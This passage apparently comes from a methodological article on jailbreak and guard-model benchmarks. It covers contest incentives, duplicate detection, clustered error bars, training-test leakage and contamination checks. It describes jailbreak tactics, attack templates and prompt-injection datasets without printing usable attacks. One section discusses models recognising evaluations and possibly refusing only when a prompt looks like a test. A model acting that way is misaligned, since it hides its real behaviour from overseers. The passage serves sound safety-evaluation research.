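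Prompts based on real users' tactics can be much longer than plain requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an average of about 18 tokens for HarmBench requests and 142 for WildJailbreak's harmful prompts. But each WildJailbreak prompt combines two to seven tactics, so an attack that a person types may well be shorter.

### What contests reward

Contestants write prompts to suit the contest's rules. In Anthropic's contest, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the goal is to find one method that gets detailed responses to all eight set questions. A criminal may need an answer to only one question. The search for general methods may help explain why expert attacks often look nothing like ordinary messages. Most of the 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) came from experienced testers, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers.

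Grading rules can also distort the entries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which participants mainly exploited the way graders awarded marks instead of getting around the defences. Some of the ten questions were also much harder to get answered than others, so the choice of questions affected the result. The paper recommends using questions that a malicious person would need answered. That makes the goal more realistic, but contestants still compete for prizes and don't risk prosecution, so they may write differently from criminals.

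### Why blunt requests are still useful

Anyone can type a plain harmful request, so a model that complies with one is unsafe even against people with no skill. In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 complied with 36% of HarmBench's standard requests as written, which is a serious failure whether or not most attackers write that way. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, uses the same kind of request for its main experiments because models should be able to handle it.

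A blunt request also leaves no doubt about what the sender wants. A model's failure to refuse it is therefore easier to judge than a failure on a disguised request, which could pass for an innocent question. Maple and colleagues use plain requests as their baseline.

Passing such a test is only a minimum, though. GPT-4o complied with none of AdvBench's 207 original requests, but with 81% of them after rewording.

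## How much of a collection is repetition, and what does that do to the score?

It is useful to test whether a model refuses a blunt request, but testing it on twenty slightly different versions adds little. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests mention a bomb. At least 13 of these ask for instructions for making one, and differ mainly in whether the instructions are called a tutorial, a manual or a step-by-step guide. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse the others, and every refusal lowers its attack success rate (ASR).

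### Four kinds of repetition

Prompts can repeat one another in several ways:

- Exact copies have the same text, apart perhaps from capitals and spacing.
- Near-duplicates share most of their text, like "Write a fake doctor's note" and "Write a fake doctor's letter".
- Rewordings ask for the same thing in different language, like "Write a fake doctor's note" and "I need a medical certificate for an illness I never had".
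- Prompts built from one template share an attack technique and its wording but contain different requests. The employee's play could ask for a fake doctor's note or a fake payslip.

Exact copies are common in raw contest logs. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes the email contest, reports 461,640 submissions but only 208,095 distinct prompts, partly because entrants could try the same email against several versions of the challenge. Those copies are useful for studying the defences the entrants faced, but someone testing a new model needs each text only once.

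Templates multiply a collection's size. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) puts AdvBench's 520 requests into six attack templates to get 3,120 prompts. Six templates are a small sample for any claim about attack techniques in general.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks from a model's internal activity, found that the prompts in one released set of attacks shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string added at the end. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 requests, 520 from AdvBench and 330 from another collection. The new set is far more varied, but its total of 850 includes every near-duplicate in AdvBench as a separate request.

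### Finding the repeats

To find exact copies, a tester first normalises the texts, for example by converting them to lower case and removing extra spaces. A hash function then turns each text into a short code, and texts with the same code are almost certainly copies. This is fast even for a large collection, but it misses near-copies because changing a single word changes the code.

Finding near-duplicates requires comparing the texts' contents. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* introduces one method, which breaks each text into short overlapping sequences of words or characters, called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either.

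Comparing every pair this way is slow for a large collection. The distinct LLMail-Inject prompts alone form over 21 billion pairs. MinHash reduces the work by giving every shingle a random-looking number and keeping only the smallest number for each text. Every shingle in a pair of texts is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that the two texts have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many numberings gives each text a list of minimums, called a signature.

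The tester then cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares only those texts that match completely in at least one band. If two texts have similarity s, they match in a given band with probability s^r and fail to match in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) uses this to derive the chance that the method picks out the pair:

chance of comparing the pair = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

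*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which removes duplicates from text for training language models, uses sequences of five characters and 14 bands of eight numbers. It then estimates the similarity of each pair it has picked out, links those that reach 0.8, and keeps one text from each linked group. *Zyda* (2024), another training dataset, uses 32 bands of four to look for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.4, and nine bands of 13 for a threshold of 0.8. The formula gives these chances of picking out a pair:

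| Similarity of the pair | 32 bands of 4 | 14 bands of 8 | 9 bands of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 56% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 99% | 21% | 1% |
| 0.8 | nearly 100% | 92% | 40% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 93% |

The Zyda paper reports that most of the matching texts looked very similar at the 0.8 threshold, while duplicates across formats began to appear at 0.4.

Similarity thresholds that suit web pages can work badly on prompts. The requests for a fake doctor's note and a fake doctor's letter share 18 of their 28 five-character sequences, for a similarity of 0.64. At a threshold of 0.8, they would count as unrelated, although only the last word differs. Long templates cause the opposite error. If two prompts share 1,000 sequences from a template and each request adds 60 of its own, their similarity is 0.89, so the same threshold would merge two different requests. Testers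 should compare requests and templates separately when they can.

To find rewordings that share few words, testers can compare embeddings instead. Golchin and Wetter calculated the cosine similarity of all 134,940 pairs of requests in AdvBench. They chose a model designed for finding and grouping similar texts, because many of the requests begin with the same words and other models' embeddings might have made nearly all of them look similar. But because embeddings reflect subject matter, a request to write a fake doctor's note and a question about how to spot one could have a high similarity, although only the first is harmful.

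The last step is to group the matches and read them. Most methods link every pair above the threshold and treat all connected prompts as one group. This can create chains, where a request for a fake doctor's note matches one for a fake prescription, which matches one for a fake passport, so the note and passport requests end up in one group even if they are not very similar. Reading the largest groups will reveal most chains, and reading pairs just above and below the threshold shows whether it is set sensibly.

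### How the threshold changes the count

Golchin and Wetter found that over 11% of AdvBench's requests had at least one near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.99. The share was over 45% at 0.95 and about 89% at 0.85, leaving only about 11% of the requests unique. In a random sample of 520 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, nearly 94% were unique at 0.85.

HarmBench's 200 standard requests were much less repetitive. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of an equally large GSM8K sample. At 0.9, Golchin and Wetter kept all 200, so none counted as near-duplicates. *TwinBreak* (2025) describes HarmBench as a version of AdvBench without the redundancy, which is true at 0.9 but slightly overstated at 0.85.

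Golchin and Wetter use samples of the same size because a request in a larger collection is more likely to have a match. They consider GSM8K a lenient standard, since nobody expects school maths problems to be as varied as attacks. But the comparison may be harder on AdvBench than they suggest, because AdvBench's short instructions often share an opening and a subject, while maths problems describe different people and objects. Two different AdvBench requests can therefore have similar embeddings, so the figures at 0.95 and 0.99 are better evidence of real repetition than the one at 0.85.

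A tester would also remove fewer requests than the number that have a near-duplicate, because one request from each group stays. At a threshold of 0.9, Golchin and Wetter kept 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests. Mazeika and colleagues had counted only 58 distinct ones. Both counts can be reasonable, because whether two requests are duplicates depends on what is being tested. "Steal a colleague's password" and "steal a customer's password" are the same request in a test of whether a model helps with theft, but not in a test of whether it protects customers.

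A search for identical text would find very little of this repetition. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combined nine public sources containing 56,271 prompts, both harmful and harmless, and had 43,523 left after removing duplicates. It reserved five of the sources, including AdvBench and HarmBench, for one test. Those five had 3,433 prompts before cleaning, and the test used 3,296, which is 137 fewer. Golchin and Wetter's method at 0.9 would have removed 313 from AdvBench alone, so the cleaning must have left most of AdvBench's near-duplicates in place.

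Fomin compared 18 datasets and found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All of these were harmless texts, such as common instructions and email headers. The datasets shared no malicious prompts, but they don't include JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT, which both borrowed requests from AdvBench. Fomin didn't count repeats within a dataset, but found that texts from the same dataset were more alike on average (similarity of 0.635) than texts from different ones (0.545).

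### Repetition can move the score either way

Suppose a collection has 100 distinct requests, and a model complies with ten of them, for an ASR of 10%. Adding 100 copies of a request that the model refuses would lower the ASR to 5%, while adding 100 copies of one that it complies with would raise the ASR to 55%, even though the model hasn't changed in either case.

*R+R* (2025) makes the same point about datasets for repairing security flaws in software, where a duplicate in the test set raises or lowers the score depending on whether the model repaired it correctly. The size of the error depends on whether the large groups have unusually high or low ASRs. If m is the number of prompts in a group and f is that group's ASR, then

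score with copies − score with one prompt per group = Cov(m, f) ÷ average m

where Cov(m, f) is the covariance, which is positive when larger groups tend to have higher ASRs. If group size and ASR are unrelated, the copies cause no bias on average.

Golchin and Wetter think repetition makes models look safer, because a harmful aim that a model handles well can dominate the test. This is plausible for AdvBench, since developers have had years to train on its most common subjects. But Golchin and Wetter sent only the 207 remaining requests to their models, so they didn't measure the effect. The average ASR on those requests was 3.86%, or about eight successes. If the models had refused all 313 removed requests, the ASR on the full collection would have been about 1.5%. Repetition could therefore have lowered the average by at most 2.3 percentage points, assuming the models would have responded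 to the 207 the same way in a full run. It could have raised the average by much more if the successes came from large groups of similar requests.

Keeping one prompt from each group gives every group equal weight, which may not be the right weighting because attackers may ask for some things far more often than others. But the number of copies in AdvBench or LLMail-Inject isn't a good estimate of how common an attack is in practice either. The number in AdvBench depends on what a language model happened to generate from 50 examples, and the number in LLMail-Inject depends on how often contestants resubmitted an email.

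### Fewer independent prompts than the total suggests

Even when copies don't bias a score, they make it less precise than the number of prompts implies. The margin of error in the earlier section assumed independent prompts, and near-duplicates tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it with Kish's design effect, which Kaur applies to safety tests:

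effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average group size, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and if ρ is 1, every prompt in a group has the same result.

For 1,000 prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 1,000 ÷ 8.2, or about 122 independent prompts. At an ASR of 10%, the margin of error is then about 5.3 percentage points instead of 1.9. Weak correlation matters too if the groups are large. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent prompts.

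A tester who has the result for every prompt doesn't need to guess ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which use the groups directly. For each group, the tester adds up how far each result is above or below the overall average, and calls the total D. Then, approximately,

standard error = √(sum of D² over all groups) ÷ n

Suppose 1,000 prompts form 100 groups of ten, and attacks succeed on every prompt in ten of the groups and on none in the others. The ASR is 10%. Each prompt in a successful group is 0.9 above the average, so the group's total, D, is 9. For each of the other groups, D is −1. The squares of D add up to 900, so the standard error is √900/1,000, or 3 percentage points. The usual formula, which ignores the groups, gives 0.95 percentage points.

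*Adding Error Bars to Evals* also reports the effect of this correction on three tests of ability, using Anthropic's models. MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, is the most similar to a collection of reworded requests. Its standard error was 1.88 times as large with clustering. By Kish's formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as about 700 independent ones. The standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Correlations on safety tests could be higher or lower, so testers should estimate them for each collection.

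Identical prompts within a group can still produce different results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on a small Llama model under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the output is. The outcome changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Most of those prompts still had a strong majority outcome, so results from repeated copies would be highly but not perfectly correlated.

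A test in which no attack succeeds needs particular care. Suppose 1% of all attacks would succeed against a system, and a tester tries 1,000 independent ones. The chance that none succeeds is about one in 23,000. If the 1,000 prompts are instead 100 groups of ten, and each group succeeds or fails as a whole, that chance is about 37%. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formulas for such cases, because the effective sample size is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the groups.

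Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50. AdvBench, with 58 distinct requests by Mazeika and colleagues' count, would barely meet it. *Position* (2025), a paper on small test sets, compared several ways of calculating margins of error on simulated grouped questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that modelled the groups contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

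Comparisons between systems have the same weakness. In the earlier example, system A did worse than system B on nine of the ten prompts where their results differed. If those nine were near-duplicates of one request, they would provide little more evidence than a single prompt.

### Duplicates on both sides of a split

People who build guard models often train the guard on a random part of a collection and test it on the rest. If a test prompt has a near-duplicate in the training part, the guard has effectively seen the answer, which researchers call leakage. In the software-repair dataset VulRepair, *R+R* found 796 duplicates shared between 6,776 training samples and 1,707 test samples.

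Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, shows how uninformative a random split can be. Most of the dataset's 5,441 prompts combine one of 12 task templates with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction. Akhi trained a small classifier, which scored 100% accuracy on a randomly held-out tenth of the training pool. Over 70% of those test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. On a separate test set, with different documents and instructions and three attack types absent from training, accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for labelling every prompt malicious.

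Duplicates don't explain the whole gap of almost 25 points, because the harder test also had unfamiliar attacks. When Akhi added just 24 examples of two missing types to the training data, accuracy on the part of the test that covers unfamiliar attacks rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Akhi concludes that the classifier mainly lacked exposure to those types. But Akhi generated the 24 examples in the same way as the test prompts, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the generator's patterns.

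*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) isolates the effect of duplicates more cleanly, although it studies a different problem, recognising malicious software from pictures of its code. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and made no measurable difference on the two with little or none. Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself, so the researchers kept a clean test set and trained some models on one image from each group of near-duplicates and others on random images with their duplicates. The duplicates didn't bring accuracy back up towards its earlier level, so the original scores had been high because test images had copies in the training data.

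Checking for identical text isn't enough to prevent leakage. Majhi and colleagues split their data randomly and used hashes to confirm that no text appeared in both the training and test sets, but two prompts with the same template and different requests would pass that check. Three simple classifiers based on word and character frequencies had F1 scores of about 0.96 on this split. When the test prompts came from five sources that weren't in the training set, F1 fell to about 0.4. Leakage may explain part of the fall, but so may the change in the type of prompt, because the new sources contained mostly plain requests while the training sources contained many elaborate jailbreaks.

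A safer procedure is to group similar prompts before splitting the collection, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. For prompts that combine templates and requests, the test set should contain new templates as well as new requests. Otherwise a guard can score well by recognising a template from the training set, even if it would miss the same request in any other template.

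### When rewordings are useful

Removing every reworded request would lose a useful test of whether a model refuses consistently, like the one SORRY-Bench's altered versions provide. If a model refuses only some wordings of a request, an attacker can keep rephrasing it until the model complies.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tests this with rewordings that the researchers prepared in advance and sent unchanged to every model. They paraphrased requests by translating them into a language such as Japanese or Finnish and back, then looked for a version whose text was neither nearly identical to the original nor suspiciously different. They used translation software because it doesn't refuse harmful text. A language model then checked whether each version kept the original request's aim.

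Guard models can also be sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) gave Llama Guard 3 different refusals to the same request, all of them safe. A standard refusal had an average safety score of 0.999 out of 1, and "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" averaged 0.962. But for at least one request the two scores differed by 0.98, which means the model rated the polite change of subject as almost completely unsafe. A collection with only one wording would not reveal this difference.

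*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) takes the same approach to harmless prompts. Its ParaGuard collection has about 10,000 originals and rewordings, and excludes rewordings that share more than 90% of their characters with the original. Each original is grouped with its rewordings to show whether a model answers one version of a harmless question and refuses another.

The results should be scored by group. Suppose a tester writes five versions of each of 100 requests, and 50 of the 500 prompts succeed. The ASR is 10%, but that could describe two very different models:

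| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts | One version of each of 50 requests | All five versions of ten requests |
| ASR over all prompts | 10% | 10% |
| Requests with at least one success (union coverage) | 50% | 10% |
| Requests with mixed results | 50% | 0% |

Model B consistently fails to refuse requests on those ten subjects, which its developer might fix by training it on them. Model A's refusals depend on how a request is worded, so more training on the original wording probably wouldn't help much.

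Union coverage rises as the tester adds versions of a request, so comparisons should use the same number of versions for every request. Some mixed results will also be due to chance. Sending the original request five times would show how much the results vary without any rewording.

Reports should make clear whether they count prompts, responses or groups. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, there were between four and 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses.

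## How can training overlap raise a robustness score, and how can it be detected?

A careless split can put some of a guard's test data into its training set. Developers can also train a model on a public collection that somebody else built, such as AdvBench.

### A real repair, and a misleading score

Training a chatbot to refuse a known attack makes it safer, whereas a student who memorises the answers to a maths exam learns no maths. Suppose a developer learns that the employee's play gets a fake doctor's note out of its chatbot, and trains the chatbot to refuse that prompt. Anyone who copies the prompt from a forum will now get a refusal. Developers should do this for every public attack they can find, but they shouldn't treat the better score as evidence about attacks that weren't in the training data.

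A simple formula shows the size of the error. Let R be the share of attacks that a system resists (1 − ASR), and c the share of test prompts that overlap with its training data. Then

R_observed = c × R_seen + (1 − c) × R_unseen

Suppose a system trained on 60% of the prompts resists 98% of those and 70% of the rest, for a score of 86.8%. A second system, trained on none of the prompts, resists 80%. It scores lower even though it is better at resisting unfamiliar attacks. At these rates, the first system would score higher whenever it had trained on more than about 36% of the prompts.

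The score exceeds R_unseen by c × (R_seen − R_unseen), or 16.8 percentage points in this example. The inflation therefore depends on the gap between R_seen and R_unseen as well as on the overlap. If a system handles new prompts as well as old ones, even a large overlap doesn't inflate the score. Calculating R_unseen from a published score requires R_seen as well as c. With a score of 86.8% and an overlap of 60%, the system resists 82% of unseen prompts if R_seen is 90%, but 67% if R_seen is 100%.

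The formula also counts every prompt as either seen or unseen, but a new request in a familiar template is somewhere in between. The prompts it counts as unseen are often closer to the training data than a real attacker's next prompt would be.

### How test prompts and their relatives enter training

The most direct way to raise a robustness score is to train on the test itself, which can happen by accident. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small guard model for Russian and English whose training data came from thousands of sources. They later found that at least 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection test overlapped with that data. They had used the test's original repository as a training source and had turned some of its prompts into disguised variants to train on. They also flag one of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards. Its training data comes partly from Aegis-2.0,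 a set of labelled prompts and responses, and overlaps with the portions held out for testing.

A developer who never downloads a collection may still train on it through web data, since papers print sample prompts and repositories hold whole files. Training on an attack alone doesn't teach a model to refuse it, but training on web pages that show the attack alongside a refusal might. Attack templates spread in the same way. In the attack portion of the S-Eval benchmark, 10.0% of the prompts overlapped with the training data for Oblakov and colleagues' guard model. These prompts were all in one category, whose public templates appeared word for word in the training data. That data also included 19,398 examples that put harmful requests into jailbreak templates, many of them from public attack tools. If a tester used the same tools with entirely new requests, the guard would still recognise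 the techniques.

Synthetic training data can resemble a benchmark without containing any of its prompts. *WildGuard* (2024) introduces a guard model of the same name, trained partly on harmless prompts that GPT-4 wrote in the style of XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. The paper also examines an early classifier's mistakes, several kinds of which involved responses to XSTest prompts, and generates more responses of those kinds for training. It then uses responses to XSTest prompts as one of its tests.

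Training and test data can also come from the same source. WildGuard was trained on 3,099 prompts from the training portion of the first Aegis dataset and tested on the test portion. Leaving out all the annotator-written training prompts, including those 3,099, lowered F1 on Aegis from 89.4 to 79.4 but raised it slightly on HarmBench, from 98.9 to 99.4. Similarly, leaving out prompts from real chatbot users, only about 2% of the training data, lowered F1 on ToxicChat from 70.8 to 60.5. Some of those prompts came from LMSYS, which hosted the chatbot behind ToxicChat.

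These gains may be partly genuine, since a guard trained on real users' messages should be better at classifying them. But the scores are then a guide to how the guard will perform on more prompts from the same sources. Guards trained on other datasets also do better on their own data. In *WildGuard*'s comparison, BeaverDam, which was trained on the BeaverTails dataset, had the best F1 on the BeaverTails test set, at 89.9, but scored only 58.4 on HarmBench. One of HarmBench's own classifiers had the best F1 on HarmBench, at 87.0, but scored 75.2 on BeaverTails. Possible reasons include familiarity with the text and with each dataset's rules for what counts as harmful.

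### Choosing the version that scores best

A developer can fit a system to a test without training on any of its prompts, by using the test scores to choose among versions. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, and tries them all on the same 200 prompts. If the results vary independently, the best version will have a measured ASR of about 6%. If the developer publishes only that score, they will appear to have made progress. In practice the versions would tend to fail on the same prompts, so the effect would be smaller.

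Oblakov and colleagues used three test sets to decide which changes to a guard to keep, and they didn't record how often they consulted each one. They ran the finished guard once on a fourth set they had reserved. It wrongly flagged 56.3% of the safe responses in that set, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% in two of the first three. They warn that the difference isn't a clean measure of over-tuning, because the reserved set has only 71 safe responses, and those are role-play continuations of jailbreak attempts.

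Choosing a guard's settings separately for each benchmark can also raise its score. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard with a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The report averages results over seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever mode did better on each, and the largest version gets an average F1 of 90.0. Using one mode throughout would give 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard. The report discloses this choice, and there is a case for it because the benchmarks disagree about borderline prompts. A buyer with a clear policy could also choose a mode, but would have to do so without a test's correct labels.

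### Recognising the test as it runs

A model may also behave differently because it detects that a prompt is part of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Blunt one-line requests like those in AdvBench probably make tests easier to detect.

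A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. If it does refuse because a prompt looks like a test, the refusal doesn't fix the weakness the way training on a known attack does. The chatbot might refuse to write a fake doctor's note when the request arrives alone in a test-like format, but write one for an employee in the middle of an ordinary conversation. Removing every benchmark prompt from the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the model doesn't need to have memorised the test.

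Testers can check for test recognition by sending the same request both alone and in a realistic context, with an operator's instructions and some earlier conversation. A higher ASR in the realistic context would be consistent with test recognition, but the context could also have made the request look more innocent. Testers should therefore vary the harmless-looking context across several versions.

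### What guard-model reports disclose

To estimate c for a guard model, a reader needs to know what data the model was trained on and whether its developers checked that data for overlap with the tests. Three recent reports differ greatly on both points.

| Guard model | Training data | Check against test collections |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86,759 items, with counts by source; released by the developers | None described for the public benchmarks |
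| Qwen3Guard | Over 1.19 million items, with shares by language; the starting prompts are unnamed | None described |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 464,092 items, with examples of sources; private | Filtering against four test sets, then a scan for nearly all the tests it reports |

WildGuard removed near-duplicates from its generated harmful prompts, using MinHash on three-word sequences with a threshold of 0.5. This makes the training data more varied but doesn't remove prompts that overlap with the benchmarks. WildGuard also released the data, so outsiders can check for this overlap.

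Outsiders can't check Qwen3Guard's training data for overlap with benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues collected example prompts for each kind of harm and had language models write more, but they don't say where the examples came from. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions both get a perfect F1 on HarmBench's prompts in strict mode. This is only weak evidence that they were trained on HarmBench, since Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard also score about 99 there. Plain harmful requests may be easy for a guard to recognise.

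The same report gives a clearer case of a shared source. Zhao and colleagues trained a small chat model to respond more safely, using prompts from WildJailbreak's training set and ratings from Qwen3Guard, then tested it on WildJailbreak's evaluation set. With reasoning turned off, the share of responses that WildGuard rated safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1%. The share rated safe by a second judge, a large Qwen model, rose from 47.5% to 86.5%. The training and test prompts both combine tactics from the same kinds of chat logs, and WildGuard's adversarial training prompts came from the method that produced WildJailbreak. The improvement is real for attacks of this type, but the test can't show how far it extends to others.

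Less information is available about older guards' training data. According to an appendix to *WildGuard*, the first Llama Guard trained on about 13,000 items, with prompts from attacks written by Anthropic's crowdworkers, but Meta didn't release the data. The training data for HarmBench's classifiers is undisclosed.

Other guards, including HiveTraceGuard-Pro, have since drawn on WildGuard's training data. Oblakov and colleagues therefore don't treat WildGuard's held-out test set as an independent check on HiveTraceGuard-Pro. A buyer may have to trace a guard's data through several earlier projects to find such a connection.

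### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test prompts. This requires access to the data, so for most commercial models only the developer can do it.

Oblakov and colleagues compared each test text with all 736,803 texts in their training data. They looked for exact matches and measured containment, the share of the test text's word sequences that also appear in a training text. To check that the search worked, they planted test prompts in the data. Exact copies had a containment of 1, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off had at least 0.7.

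The search found overlap with 21.3% of the Aegis-2.0 test prompts, even though the team had tried to remove Aegis-2.0 matches before training. Their first filter compared four-character sequences and would have deleted 92–96% of the candidate training examples. A stricter rule for near-matches also deleted too many harmless examples the team had deliberately written to resemble harmful ones. So for most of the data, they removed only exact copies of at least 40 characters and flagged near-matches for review. Filtering a guard's training data is harder than filtering ordinary web text because the guard needs those harmless lookalikes.

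A search that compares words also misses translations. The Russian and English versions of the prompt-injection test contain the same 4,417 attacks, but the search found 27.1% overlap for the Russian version and 0.07% for the English one. A guard trained on an attack in Russian may well detect it in English. The search can also miss prompts that the team disguised with changed letters or symbols.

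Overlap checks designed for other tests may work poorly on harmful requests. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes a small general-purpose model, rejects a training example if it shares a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark and has a similarity ratio of at least 0.60, based on the longest sequence the texts share in the same order. The final check removed 23 examples linked to reasoning benchmarks, though the paper says that its check "is not a proof of zero contamination". Harmful requests are often much shorter than reasoning problems. Those in HarmBench average about 18 tokens, so changing one word in the middle could leave no shared run of 13.

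A search also detects overlap only with the benchmarks it covers, and only if the software processes them correctly. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes removing matches with every portion of every benchmark in its test suite. The first version of the removal tool failed on two reading tests, one because of a preprocessing error and the other because its short questions about long passages didn't fit the method. The developers concentrated the removal on the later stages of training, citing evidence that models memorise most near the end.

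After finding the overlapping prompts, a tester can remove them and recalculate the score. When Oblakov and colleagues removed 199 exact matches from Aegis-2.0, F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. It was 0.809 under the strictest rule, which left 1,570 of the 1,964 prompts. On the Russian injection test, the guard had missed only four attacks, so no removal could change its detection rate much. Oblakov and colleagues warn against treating that rate as evidence about new attacks. The remaining prompts come from the same repository as the removed ones, so a stable score shows only that the exact copies weren't responsible for the result.

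### Testing the model for traces of the text

A tester who doesn't have the training data can look for signs that a model has memorised a collection. Most methods for doing this date from before 2025 and were designed for exam-style tests.

One way to detect overlap is for the collection's author to put a canary string, a long random code, in every file before release. Developers can then search their training data for the code and discard the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the code, it was almost certainly trained on text containing it. But people often copy harmful requests into spreadsheets, papers or other datasets without the code, so a model that can't reproduce the code may still have trained on every prompt.

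Completion tests give the model the first half of a test item and check whether it produces the exact second half. Likelihood tests measure the probability the model assigns to the item's wording, on the assumption that memorised text will score unusually high. Both can give false alarms on formulaic text. Many AdvBench requests use the same few phrases, so a model could complete them without having seen them.

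Missed contamination is a more serious problem for safety tests. A guard learns to predict a label, which may not require it to learn the prompt's wording. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, for example, was trained only to predict the "safe" or "unsafe" label and the end marker, not the prompt itself. It could learn to flag a whole collection without becoming much better at reciting it. The same is true when developers reward a chat model for safe responses it wrote itself, as Zhao and colleagues did. Refusals don't reveal which prompts a model was trained on either, since "I can't help with that" is a suitable response to thousands of them. A chat model may also refuse to complete a harmful request that it has memorized.

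The method in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, by Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), uses the order of the items. If the order in a published file is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should find it no more probable than any other order. The tester calculates the probability of the items in their published order and in many shuffled orders. Then

p = (1 + shuffles at least as probable as the original) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

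If the model assigns the file's published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01, which is good evidence that the model has seen the file. Unlike most likelihood tests, this one controls the rate of false alarms.

That guarantee fails if the order isn't arbitrary. In a file sorted by kind of harm, each request helps to predict the next, so even an uncontaminated model may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Shuffling only within each kind of harm would fix this. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it detects only training on the items in their published order. Safety training usually shuffles its examples, so a model could train on all of AdvBench and still pass the test.

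*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) lists newer approaches, including the kernel divergence score. This score is computed by fine-tuning a model on the test items and measuring how much their embeddings change relative to one another, since the embeddings of unfamiliar items should change more. It may suit guards better because it doesn't depend on reciting text, but it requires access to the model's weights.

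### Comparing familiar and new prompts

Refusals contain little text for a system to recite, so comparing its behaviour on different prompts is usually more informative about safety training. The simplest comparison is to write new prompts and check whether the system does worse on them than on the existing ones.

The best-known precedent for this is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), for which Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the two sets on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. A model that did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K had probably benefited from training on GSM8K or something close to it.

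Matching attacks for difficulty is harder because there is no equivalent of the human solve rate, and a prompt's difficulty depends on the system under attack. Testers could run the old and new prompts on several models released before the old collection, then choose new prompts that succeed about as often as the old ones. This would at least rule out the possibility that the new attacks are stronger against every model, although the two sets may still differ in difficulty on newer models.

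Young compared ten guards on public prompts and 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts, one by 57 percentage points, but the two sets weren't matched. Many of the new prompts present harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may be harder to recognise whether or not a guard has seen the public prompts. The public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300 by the paper's totals, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guard that approved everything would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones, a gap of about 32 points without any contamination. Comparing detection rates on harmful prompts alone would remove the effect of the different shares.

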